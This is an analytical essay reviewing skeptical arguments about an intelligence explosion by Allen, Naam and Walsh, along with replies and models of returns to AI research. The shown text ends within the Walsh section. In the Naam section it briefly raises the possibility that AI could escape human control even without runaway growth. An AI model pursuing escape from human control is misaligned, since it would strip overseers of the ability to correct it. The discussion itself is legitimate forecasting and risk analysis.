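# Four skeptical essays on the intelligence explosion: Allen, Naam, Walsh and Chollet

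## The argument for an intelligence explosion, and Paul Allen's "complexity brake" (2011)

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines surpass people at designing machines and design still better ones, which then do the same, until they far exceed human intelligence. The British statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Four essays published between 2011 and 2017 criticize different parts of the idea. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the date by which enthusiasts expected it. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam doubted that it would come suddenly. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubted that there would be runaway growth at all, and the software engineer François Chollet rejected the notion of intelligence behind the argument. Allen, Naam and Walsh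 do not argue that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible.

The dispute centres on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds a successor, and the new system carries out the next round of improvement. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability within minutes, days or weeks; a soft takeoff takes years or decades.

"Singularity" is a looser word for the same event, or for the period of change around it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished several uses. Some people mean only that ever faster technological change will have unpredictable consequences, while others mean a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He took Good's recursive mechanism as the core sense. Usage has not settled since. In a July report on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Fortune (2026) applied the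 word to the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. Altman had told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

### Good's loop and Kurzweil's date

Good's reasoning takes only a few lines, and it goes as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
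3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone, since a machine might be a better designer than any human and still be unable to improve on itself. Chalmers argued that if humans designed the machine, and it can design something more intelligent than anything humans can design, then it can design something more intelligent than itself. This extends the argument by only one generation. For later generations, he relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

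The argument depends heavily on the thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point, and Chalmers suggested a hundredfold increase as a stand-in for superintelligence. But he also considered a case in which a 10% gain allows only a 5% gain at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above where they began. Chalmers thought that denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. He needed it to hold only over a limited range, for some suitable class of systems, but he did not offer much evidence that it does. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad makes the same criticism, saying that Chalmers supported the thesis "only briefly".

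In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He drew an analogy with evolution. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out possibilities in their heads, and machines would run such trials faster still. Chalmers gave a numerical version of the argument, which he traced to Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and the workers themselves run on the computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The intervals never total more than four years, however many doublings there are. Chalmers acknowledged that physics would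 stop the series at some point. Vinge was describing a hard takeoff when he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after greater-than-human intelligence arrived. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The forecast that Allen and Greaves set out to rebut came instead from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the singularity at around 2045 by extending historical trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of an evolutionary process yields more capable methods, which people use to create the next stage, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. Each method eventually reaches its limits, but a new one then takes over and the growth continues. His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three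 years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil considered Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, only the fifth in a series of methods, and he expected it to end by 2019. He also estimated that the pace of technical progress as a whole was doubling every decade, which would multiply it by about a thousand over a century. By his calculation, the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

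Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures the fabric of human history, not to mean infinity. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, which an outside observer can hardly see past. He told Science Friday that he was sticking with 2045 as the date, and in September 2026 the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported that he still held to his old forecasts.

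Good's loop and Kurzweil's date are separate claims, though Kurzweil believes both (he too expects machines to redesign their own thinking). The loop could be sound but not start until 2300, or computers could follow Kurzweil's curves to 2045 without anyone knowing how to make them design anything. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century, but his error about the date doesn't affect steps 2 to 4. Chalmers took the explosion seriously without sharing Kurzweil's timeline. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, because the bottleneck was software and extrapolating from hardware was a poor guide to it.

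### The essay: why the singularity isn't near

Allen and Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. Its title reverses that of Kurzweil's best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near*. They also begin with the singularity as Vinge and Kurzweil describe it, a tipping point after which smarter and smarter machines surpass all human capabilities. They suppose that this "might one day occur", but think it will take a very long time.

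They point out that Kurzweil's laws are statements about how past rates of progress predict future rates, not physical laws, and that they "will work until they don't". The extrapolations also depend heavily on an assumed supply of ever more powerful computers. Running today's software faster would not produce the singularity, so someone would also have to write smarter software.

Few defenders of the explosion would dispute this. Vinge had already warned that devising the software would be tricky, with many false starts. The *Summary* of Thorstad's paper notes that the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The objection also keeps coming up. In October 2026 the economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, and in *The Singularity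 has been postponed* (2026) he identifies Moore's law as the key to the whole forecast.

The essay's distinctive claim is about where the smarter software would come from. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), an assessment by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reconstructs the argument as allowing three possible sources: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these by 2045.

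Allen and Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress in understanding the brain. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they typically need more specialized knowledge to describe it and increasingly complex theories to explain it. The brain is Allen and Greaves's main example, because the more closely scientists look at it, the more neural variation they find. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their remark that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Kurzweil's curve bends upward because each advance makes the next one easier, but Allen and Greaves expected advances in brain science to make further progress harder, since each one exposes more to explain.

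Allen and Greaves argue that copying a brain would still require understanding it, because a scan shows the parts and their positions but not what the parts do. They use a comparison with birds that also appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how everything works together. Little of this is known for neurons, and the complexity brake would slow the work of learning it.

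Allen and Greaves also saw no exponential progress in efforts to build an intelligence without reference to the brain. AI programs of the time were each good at one narrow thing. Children, they observed, first acquire general knowledge of the world and then refine it with specific knowledge, whereas AI researchers had mostly built narrow systems and hoped to combine them into something general. Doing better would take new theories of cognition, and they argued that the complexity brake slows progress on these just as it does on theories of the brain.

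Allen and Greaves base their argument on the view that truly significant breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". Neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research advance by slow laboratory work with occasional flashes of insight, and sometimes a new finding makes scientists revise what they thought was settled. AI Impacts lists the examples from brain science: long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons), the arrangement of the cortex in columns, and the brain's ability to rewire itself. Nobody could have predicted these by extrapolating a trend. Allen and Greaves conclude that people will still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity is near.

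Allen and Greaves dispute only the timing of step 1 in Good's argument. They do not show that an ultraintelligent machine, once built, would fail to build a better one. Vinge had come closer to that objection in 1993. In listing signs that the singularity was not going to happen, he imagined hardware progress levelling off because people could not automate the growing complexity of design work. Such a complexity brake on engineering would affect the loop of machines building better machines far more directly than one on neuroscience.

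### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine on 19 October (*Kurzweil responds*, 2011). He complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he parodied, since the essay cited only the 2001 article. He then answered Allen's objections one by one.

Kurzweil was not troubled that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, because many scientific laws describe the combined behaviour of many small events. In thermodynamics, each gas particle moves at random, yet the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. He claimed that technology is similar, and that overall price-performance is predictable even though single projects are not. Allen had also objected that such laws work until they don't. Kurzweil thought this confused a method with the trend it serves. The shrinking of vacuum tubes ended in the 1950s, but as the end approached, the pressure to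 find a successor grew, and engineers found one.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the behaviour of its particles, while Kurzweil had no such derivation for technology, only the curves. The curves also measure the wrong thing for this dispute, since they track the price of computation. Allen and Greaves were willing to grant that trend for the sake of argument, but they denied that understanding of cognition follows a curve of the same kind. The blogger Al Fin (2011) made a related complaint in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, which set long extracts from the two essays side by side. He read Kurzweil as inferring that all difficult problems will be solved because difficult problems have been solved before, which is only a little unfair.

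Kurzweil was stronger on biology. He read Allen as holding that every structure and neural circuit in the brain is unique, and replied that this was impossible because such a design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes. The genome, which contains the brain's design, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes once compressed, by his 2006 estimate. A genome that small can produce some 100 trillion connections because the brain repeats the same structures. Kurzweil estimated that the cortex has on the order of a billion pattern-recognizing units built on a common plan, so researchers who understand one unit can treat the rest as copies. He gave the islet cells of the pancreas as a parallel. A single cell is dauntingly complicated inside, but a model of the organ can describe what the cell does and leave out most of how it does it.

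This counts against the idea that every circuit in the brain needs its own theory. It is weaker evidence that a theory of the brain is within reach, since a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand. Kurzweil also conceded that experience and learning add significantly to the information in a brain, and added briefly that the same could be said of AI systems.

As evidence of progress in software, he cited a production-planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003, a speed-up of roughly 43 million times. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. So software does not always lag behind hardware. But mathematicians had already stated this problem exactly and knew how to solve it slowly, whereas in 2011 nobody had even a slow program for human-level thought.

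AI Impacts found the essay weakest in its claims about speed. Allen argues that progress in brain science and AI is slow and that there is far to go, so the goal will not be reached by 2045. That conclusion does not follow without measures of the remaining distance and how fast researchers are moving. Because people with at least as much expertise as Allen disagreed with him, AI Impacts treats the question as open. I think AI Impacts is right to question the essay's confidence, and the same criticism applies almost as strongly to Kurzweil, whose many measurements were of hardware.

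### Ability without a theory of the brain

The predicted date has not yet arrived, but the reason Allen and Greaves gave for doubting it has held up badly over the past fifteen years. "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition," they wrote, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity." Engineers built the AI systems of 2026 without such an understanding. These systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. To make a language model, engineers start the numbers at random values, have the program predict the next fragment of a text, measure the error, and shift every number slightly in the direction that reduces it. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of writing, then train the model further on particular tasks. Systems made this way write working software and prove new mathematical theorems,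 though their engineers did not need to know how people understand a sentence.

Many people shared Allen's premise. Good wrote in 1965 that designing an ultraintelligent machine required more understanding "about the human brain or human thought or both". Kurzweil, in his 2006 response, expected researchers to work out the principles of several hundred brain regions within about twenty years and offered this as proof that the software would come. Those twenty years have passed, and the software was developed by other methods. But Kurzweil said in both replies that the brain was not the only source of intelligent algorithms, and in 2011 he remarked that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. Good also deserves some credit for guessing that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

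Others had rejected the premise outright. Within days of the essay, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He was right in principle, but so far wrong about the method he had in mind, which was brain scanning. Chalmers had published a better argument a year earlier. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so producing intelligence does not require understanding. He listed machine learning among the possible routes, describing it as a learning algorithm that leads to AI when exposed to the right sort of environment.

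A defender of the essay can still point out that artificial neural networks began as a crude imitation of nerve cells, so brain science contributed something, though the idea was old and simple and didn't come from any great acceleration in neuroscience. Learning from huge amounts of text might also count as one of the new approaches that Allen and Greaves said would be necessary, and it follows the order they saw in children, with general knowledge first and special skills afterwards. If so, they were right that a breakthrough was needed and that nobody could schedule it, but it came sooner than they expected. Present systems also have not set off an explosion in Good's sense, so the last stretch may still require a theory of cognition. But this defends a weaker claim than the essay made. Its case for a very long wait was that the science had to come first, and a great deal of the ability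 has arrived without it.

The complexity brake may still apply to understanding these systems, as distinct from building them. A trained network is in one respect far easier to study than a brain, because researchers can read every number in it, stop it at any moment, change one part and run it again. They still can't tell from this what the numbers do together, because nobody chose the numbers for a reason that could be looked up. If the brake applies here, explanations of a network should multiply and grow more specialized as research continues, which could be tested. Kurzweil's reply suggests the opposite, that a few kinds of unit recur throughout and a description of each will cover most of the network. Neither the essay nor the reply settles which is true of artificial networks, since both were written about brains.

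If AI systems can go on improving their successors by trial, error and more training, the difficulty of understanding them need not slow Good's loop. But if at some point the next improvement depends on knowing why the last one worked, the complexity brake would slow the loop too. It would then matter whether the brake comes from the limits of human researchers or from the subject itself. Allen and Greaves wrote about human scientists, and a machine that could remember more and keep working longer might not be held back in the same way. But they described a brake in which every layer of a system reveals a more intricate one, and that would apply to any investigator. Walsh later used the brake as one of his reasons for doubting runaway growth, and Naam asked more generally whether each gain in intelligence is harder to get than the one before.

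## Ramez Naam (2014): if each gain in intelligence is harder than the last

Ramez Naam made his case in early 2014, in two guest posts on the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's blog. The first, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, called Vinge's picture of ever smarter machines arriving at ever shorter intervals "almost certainly wrong". Naam had no doubt that people could build minds in software or copy them from brains, but he doubted that such a mind could make itself vastly more intelligent almost instantly. He argued that the difficulty of hard problems grows much faster than their size, and that corporations already use their own products to design better ones without causing runaway improvement. He also thought companies had little reason to build a machine with a mind of its own.

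### Hard problems and protein folding

If a problem scales linearly, doubling its size doubles the work. Naam used chemistry as an example of much worse scaling. To calculate exactly how molecules behave, chemists would have to solve the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. With more than a few electrons, this takes so much computing that they use approximations instead. Even the fastest and crudest approximations need work proportional to N², where N is the size of the problem, so doubling the size quadruples the work. Computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet protein folding, the behaviour of drugs in the body and the design of new materials were still hard problems.

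Protein folding was an unlucky choice of example for Naam. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It learned from the many thousands of structures that biologists had already measured, rather than solving the quantum equations, and natural proteins turned out to be regular enough for this to work. The exact calculation is as hard as Naam said, but biologists could get the shapes without it.

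Yudkowsky (2013) had also used protein folding as an example, but in support of an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he imagined an AI that first improved itself enormously and then solved protein structure prediction on its way to building molecular machines. A specialized program later solved protein structure prediction without an intelligence explosion beforehand.

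### From N² to a ceiling

Naam then carried the N² over from molecules to minds, "by analogy". His reader Paul Baumbart graphed the result for the second post, which the essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes at length. "Intelligence" in the graph means the ability to do AI research. The argument needs three assumptions:

1. Designing a machine of intelligence I takes an amount of work proportional to I^p. In Naam's example p is 2, so a machine twice as intelligent takes four times the work.
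2. A designer twice as intelligent does twice as much work in the same time.
3. Every generation gets the same fixed slice of time to design its successor.

The growth ratio is a machine's intelligence divided by that of its designer. The assumptions imply that (next ratio)^p = last ratio. Naam supposed that the first AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. With p = 2, its successor is √2 times as intelligent as it is, a gain of 41% (Naam rounded it to 40%). The next gains are 19% and 9%, and they shrink so quickly that no later AI is ever more than twice as intelligent as the first. With p = 1, the ratio stays at 2, so intelligence doubles every generation.

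The original version of the post said the successor would be "only 70% as intelligent" as the AI that designed it. That figure probably came from dividing √2 by 2, without accounting for the fact that the human team had already built something twice as intelligent as itself in one slice. Naam corrected the figure in an update. Gwern, replying to the original, objected that an AI could always do better than 70% by copying itself.

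The ceiling is very sensitive to p. On the same assumptions, it is 2^(1/(p−1)) times the intelligence of the first AI. If p is 3, the ceiling is only 41% above the first AI, but if p is 1.1 it is 1,024 times the first AI's intelligence, and the machines pass a hundred times after twelve generations. Naam allowed for an exception when the difficulty is very close to linear, but he had no evidence that p is 2 or any other value. He took the exponent from a method of simulating molecules, and the number of atoms in a simulation has no known connection with the difficulty of designing a mind.

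### Letting the effort accumulate

The fixed slice of time is also an odd assumption. If every generation starts from scratch with the same amount of time, a human team of constant ability would never improve on its first machine, but real researchers build on earlier work.

The following version is a reconstruction, not something Naam wrote. It keeps his rule about cost but lets the effort add up. Let E be all the research effort so far, and suppose that reaching intelligence I requires E = I^p. An AI of intelligence I adds effort at a rate of I, so dE/dt = I. Differentiating E = I^p gives p · I^(p−1) · dI/dt = I, and therefore

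dI/dt = I^(2−p) / p

With p = 2 the right-hand side is ½, so intelligence rises at a steady pace and never meets a ceiling. With p = 1 it grows exponentially. With p below 1 the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, though some real-world limit would have to stop the growth before then. In general, each doubling takes 2^(p−1) times as long as the one before. Naam's ceiling therefore depends on the fixed slice, but his main conclusion, that intelligence doesn't run away, holds without it whenever p is above 1, because each doubling then takes longer than the last.

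Recent work on AI progress mostly uses a different number, the returns to research (r), which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the reconstruction, doubling E multiplies I by 2^(1/p), or 1/p doublings. If software efficiency can stand in for intelligence, then r = 1/p. Naam's example corresponds to r = 0.5, and progress accelerates by itself only if r is above 1.

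| p | r = 1/p | Fixed slice for each generation | Accumulating effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Each jump is larger than the last | Explosive growth |
| 1 | 1 | Doubles every generation | Exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | Ceiling at 1,024 times the first AI | Slower than exponential, no ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | Ceiling at twice the first AI | Steady growth, no ceiling |
| 3 | 0.33 | Ceiling at 1.41 times the first AI | Ever slower growth, no ceiling |

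### Intel and the cost of Moore's law

In his second argument, Naam described corporations as entities with far more than human intelligence that are already working to increase it. His favourite example was Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then run the software that helps design the next ones. This loop has helped drive Moore's law, but the time between doublings has stayed roughly constant.

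The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the constant pace of doublings only by putting vastly more labour and capital into research (cited in Thorstad 2024, *Against the singularity hypothesis*). This supports Naam's premise that each gain is harder than the last. But it weakens his analogy, because people did most of the thinking at Intel, and the company had to hire more of them since better chips do not produce more people. Intel's history therefore can't show what happens when the product itself does the research.

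The chip figures also imply a high r. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. Research effort grew about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. That gives roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, so even an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity is compatible with an r well above 1. If doubling the transistors had also doubled the ability to design chips, Intel's feedback loop would have run away. It didn't, because doubling the transistors improves design ability by far less than that.

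Thorstad's paper is the academic version of Naam's argument. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily fooled fish go first and each later catch takes longer. For example, American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it, and that even a slight decline would compound over many rounds of self-improvement. But he acknowledges that some models of an intelligence explosion already include falling research productivity, so the two sides disagree about how quickly ideas get harder to find, not whether they do.

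Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) questions such comparisons because chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a program whose rating rises linearly has exponentially rising odds of beating a fixed opponent. This objection applies better to the games than to weather forecasting, but it shows that whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale used to measure it.

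### The replies

A year before Naam's posts, Yudkowsky argued that an intelligence explosion depends on the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI can improve itself by using the gains it has already made. He compared this to a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first artificial chain reaction, in 1942, k was only 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky called the case of low returns an "intelligence fizzle". He described it much as Naam did, with gains becoming exponentially harder to achieve and self-improvement soon leveling off.

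He offered human evolution as evidence against the fizzle. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each gain. He admitted in a footnote that this was "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence is also about natural selection, and engineers might find the same steps easier or harder.

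Gwern objected that complexity theory mostly describes exact answers to the worst cases. In his second post, Naam described the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) as exponentially hard to solve exactly. Yet programs have found the best route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Small advantages can also have large effects. By Gwern's calculation, the best chess program of 2016 would have taken about 94% of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but won 99.8% of five-game matches.

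His objection about resources weakens Naam's model more. An AI that needs more computing power for its next improvement can try to get it. Suppose better AI brought its owners proportionately more computers. In the reconstruction above, effort would then accumulate at a rate of I² instead of I, and the threshold for a runaway would move from p = 1 to p = 2, the value Naam used in his example. But chip factories take years to build, so this larger feedback loop would be slow.

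Gwern also pointed out that a ceiling on machine intelligence is no comfort if it is far above human level. AI could escape our control without accelerating forever, as a runaway train does. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks diminishing returns will keep AI weak, but Naam did not think so. His claim was about speed, and if machines took decades to reach a very high ceiling, that would be a soft takeoff.

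Naam and the futurist George Dvorsky covered similar ground in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* and nearly agreed. Dvorsky said that nobody expects AI to go from zero to infinity, only to something "pretty damned high in fairly short order". Naam replied that, in that case, people should stop using the word "singularity", which in mathematics means dividing by zero. Dvorsky was "still on the fence" about a fast takeoff.

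William Hertling, another novelist, agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff, and added a practical reason. If an AI has 1,000 ideas for improving itself, each needing ten hours of training and two of testing, and has only enough computers to try one at a time, a single round takes 500 days. But Hertling still expected a soft takeoff, because software can be copied. Naam had argued that the first smarter-than-human AI would not come close to matching the tens of thousands of people whose work went into it. Hertling replied that there would soon be many copies. If the first AI needs 10,000 computers, then at the pace of Moore's law it would need 100 after ten years and only one after twenty.

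Copying gets around Naam's arithmetic because it increases the total effort without making any machine more intelligent. How much it helps depends on how well the copies can work together. Phil Trammell argued in July 2026, on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, that even millions of virtual researchers might be limited by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results.

Hertling also rejected Naam's claim about incentives, and later events have supported him. Naam's argument was mostly about sentience. He wrote that nobody wants a self-driving car that asks for a raise, and that no investor wants to wonder whether switching off a machine is murder. But he expected plenty of demand for an "AI secretary" that could follow complex instructions without feeling anything. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on roughly that product, and they now use it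 to help write the code for its successors. An intelligence explosion requires a machine that is good at designing machines, whether or not it is sentient, so the demand for AI secretaries was a sufficient incentive.

### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast some kind of software has become more efficient with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes such estimates for several kinds of software, and warns that detailed records of progress are rare. Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision (programs that interpret images) is about 1.4. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson also concluded, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which puts r above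 1.

These figures come from human researchers who had more computing power every year. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to work out what r would be once AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers. They assumed that AI would replace each researcher with thirty equally able copies, each thinking thirty times as fast. They began with the 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it in five steps:

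- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes it possible to train more capable models;
- up to 4, for improvements that come after the main training, such as better prompting;
- down to 3, because computing power for experiments would no longer be growing;
- down to 1.7, because researchers would lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware;
- down to 1.2, because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

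They took 1.2 as their median, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and estimated about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. In Naam's terms, the median p is 0.83 and the range runs from about 0.28 to 2.5. His guess of 2 falls within that range, and their distribution implies roughly a one-in-ten chance that returns are that poor or worse.

The adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. The first doubles the estimate, a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 and leaving the other steps unchanged gives a median of about 1. Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the specific numbers. The underlying measurements are also shaky, because researchers often use the number of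 people or papers in a field as a proxy for effort, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns may be high enough for explosive growth but that the evidence is not conclusive.

Most of the data in these studies concern efficiency, whereas Naam wanted to know how hard it is to design a better mind. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the returns to making AI cheaper to run from the returns to making it more capable. Some of the past gains also can't be repeated, such as those from removing duplicated text from the training data.

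Even an r above 1 does not produce the hard takeoff that Naam set out to rebut. In one calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later doubling is shorter. The growth rate is ten times higher after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year at about 20%, and they rule out thirty years in one without a major change in how AI works. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each cycle of the loop shrinks towards zero. Training a new model currently takes months, and Hertling's AI would still have to test it.

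## Toby Walsh (2016): six arguments that the singularity may never come

Naam doubted that AI would improve itself suddenly, and Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, doubted that its growth would run away at all. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) defined the singularity as the point at which people build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, quickly exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Walsh still expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, not much later than Kurzweil's 2045, but thought people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves.

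In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered all six of Walsh's arguments. He had published much the same arguments himself in 2015, so he was partly responding to his own earlier work. He agreed that an intelligence explosion might not happen but thought it more likely than Walsh did.

### Exponential growth and the choice of scale

Walsh began with two mathematical quibbles. One is that exponential growth never reaches a mathematical singularity, a point where a quantity stops having a finite value. The function 2^t doubles every unit of time and is finite at every date. The function 1/(1−t) also equals 1 at t = 0, but it reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875. It has no finite value at t = 1, when 2^t is only 2.

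Walsh's definition requires only exponential growth, which makes his denial harder to defend. In the simple model where research effort accumulates, returns to research (r) of exactly 1 produce exponential growth, so Walsh needs r to be below 1. He can still rely on the word "quickly", because a machine whose intelligence doubled every ten years would grow exponentially but take a century to become a thousand times as intelligent.

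His other quibble, illustrated earlier by chess ratings, is that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale. Walsh set the problem aside by assuming that some "appropriate and reasonable scale" exists, but the choice of scale can decide the argument. For example, a program that answers 90% of questions correctly, then 99%, then 99.9%, makes ever smaller gains in accuracy while cutting its errors tenfold each time.

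### Fast dogs and the human level

Believers in the singularity often point out that electronic circuits are much faster than nerve cells. Walsh replied, adapting an idea of Vinge's, that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also takes years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace.

Yampolskiy replied that nobody has run the experiment. He noted that people have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and guessed that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess. He added that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognize live speech but could if it ran faster. His guess is no better founded than Walsh's, and the processor example works only if somebody has already written the speech program.

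Walsh is right that speed alone is not enough, but Good's argument starts with a machine that already designs machines better than people do. If such a machine ran thirty times faster, it could do thirty years of thinking in one year, though it would still have to wait for its experiments. Walsh also credited recent advances in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, largely to bigger data sets and deeper networks. Both need more processing power, so extra computation can make a machine learning system more capable as well as faster.

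Walsh next asked why human intelligence should be a tipping point. People differ in intelligence, so believers in the singularity would have to say whether a machine must surpass the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin had shown that people are less special than they thought, and Walsh expected AI to be further evidence of this. He allowed that some tipping point might exist. In his later book *2062*, from which Scroll.in published an extract, he argued that it probably lies at or above the human level, and perhaps so far above that people are not clever enough to build a machine that reaches it.

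Yampolskiy based his defence of the human level on the Church–Turing thesis. According to this thesis, an idealized computer called a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following rules with unlimited time and paper. He inferred that human intelligence is equivalent to a machine that can carry out any computation. But apart from its limited memory, an ordinary laptop is also equivalent to such a machine, and laptops do not redesign themselves.

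A better reply is that the relevant threshold is the ability of the people who currently do AI research, because they set the pace of progress as long as machines are worse at it. This doesn't require human minds to be special. It also makes the threshold gradual, since machines can overtake researchers at one part of the job years before another. Walsh's point that a smarter machine might still fail to improve on itself is sounder, and Chalmers's argument counters it for only one generation.

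### Doing a task and improving at it

Walsh considered the "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest. In his view, believers confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. Chalmers had written that if machine learning produces a human-level AI, people will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm to produce a better AI. Walsh saw no reason to expect this. A system that learns to prove mathematical identities gets better at proving them, but its learning algorithm stays the same. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision by 2016, but the algorithms "have not improved themselves". People had made each improvement by thinking hard about the design.

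A good example in *2062* is Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people do. If Baidu trained it again from the beginning, it would take just as long as before. Walsh thought people had much the same trouble, since IQ scores rose only slowly over the twentieth century and learning a second language is as slow as it ever was. The comparison with people is weaker, because they cannot edit or copy their own brains the way engineers can edit and copy software. Yampolskiy lists both abilities among the advantages that might let an AI succeed at self-improvement.

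His direct reply was that a superintelligence, by definition, outperforms people in every field, including AI research, so it would improve its successor if improvement were possible. He admitted that this possibility "remains a speculation", and called meta-intelligence probably the strongest of the six objections.

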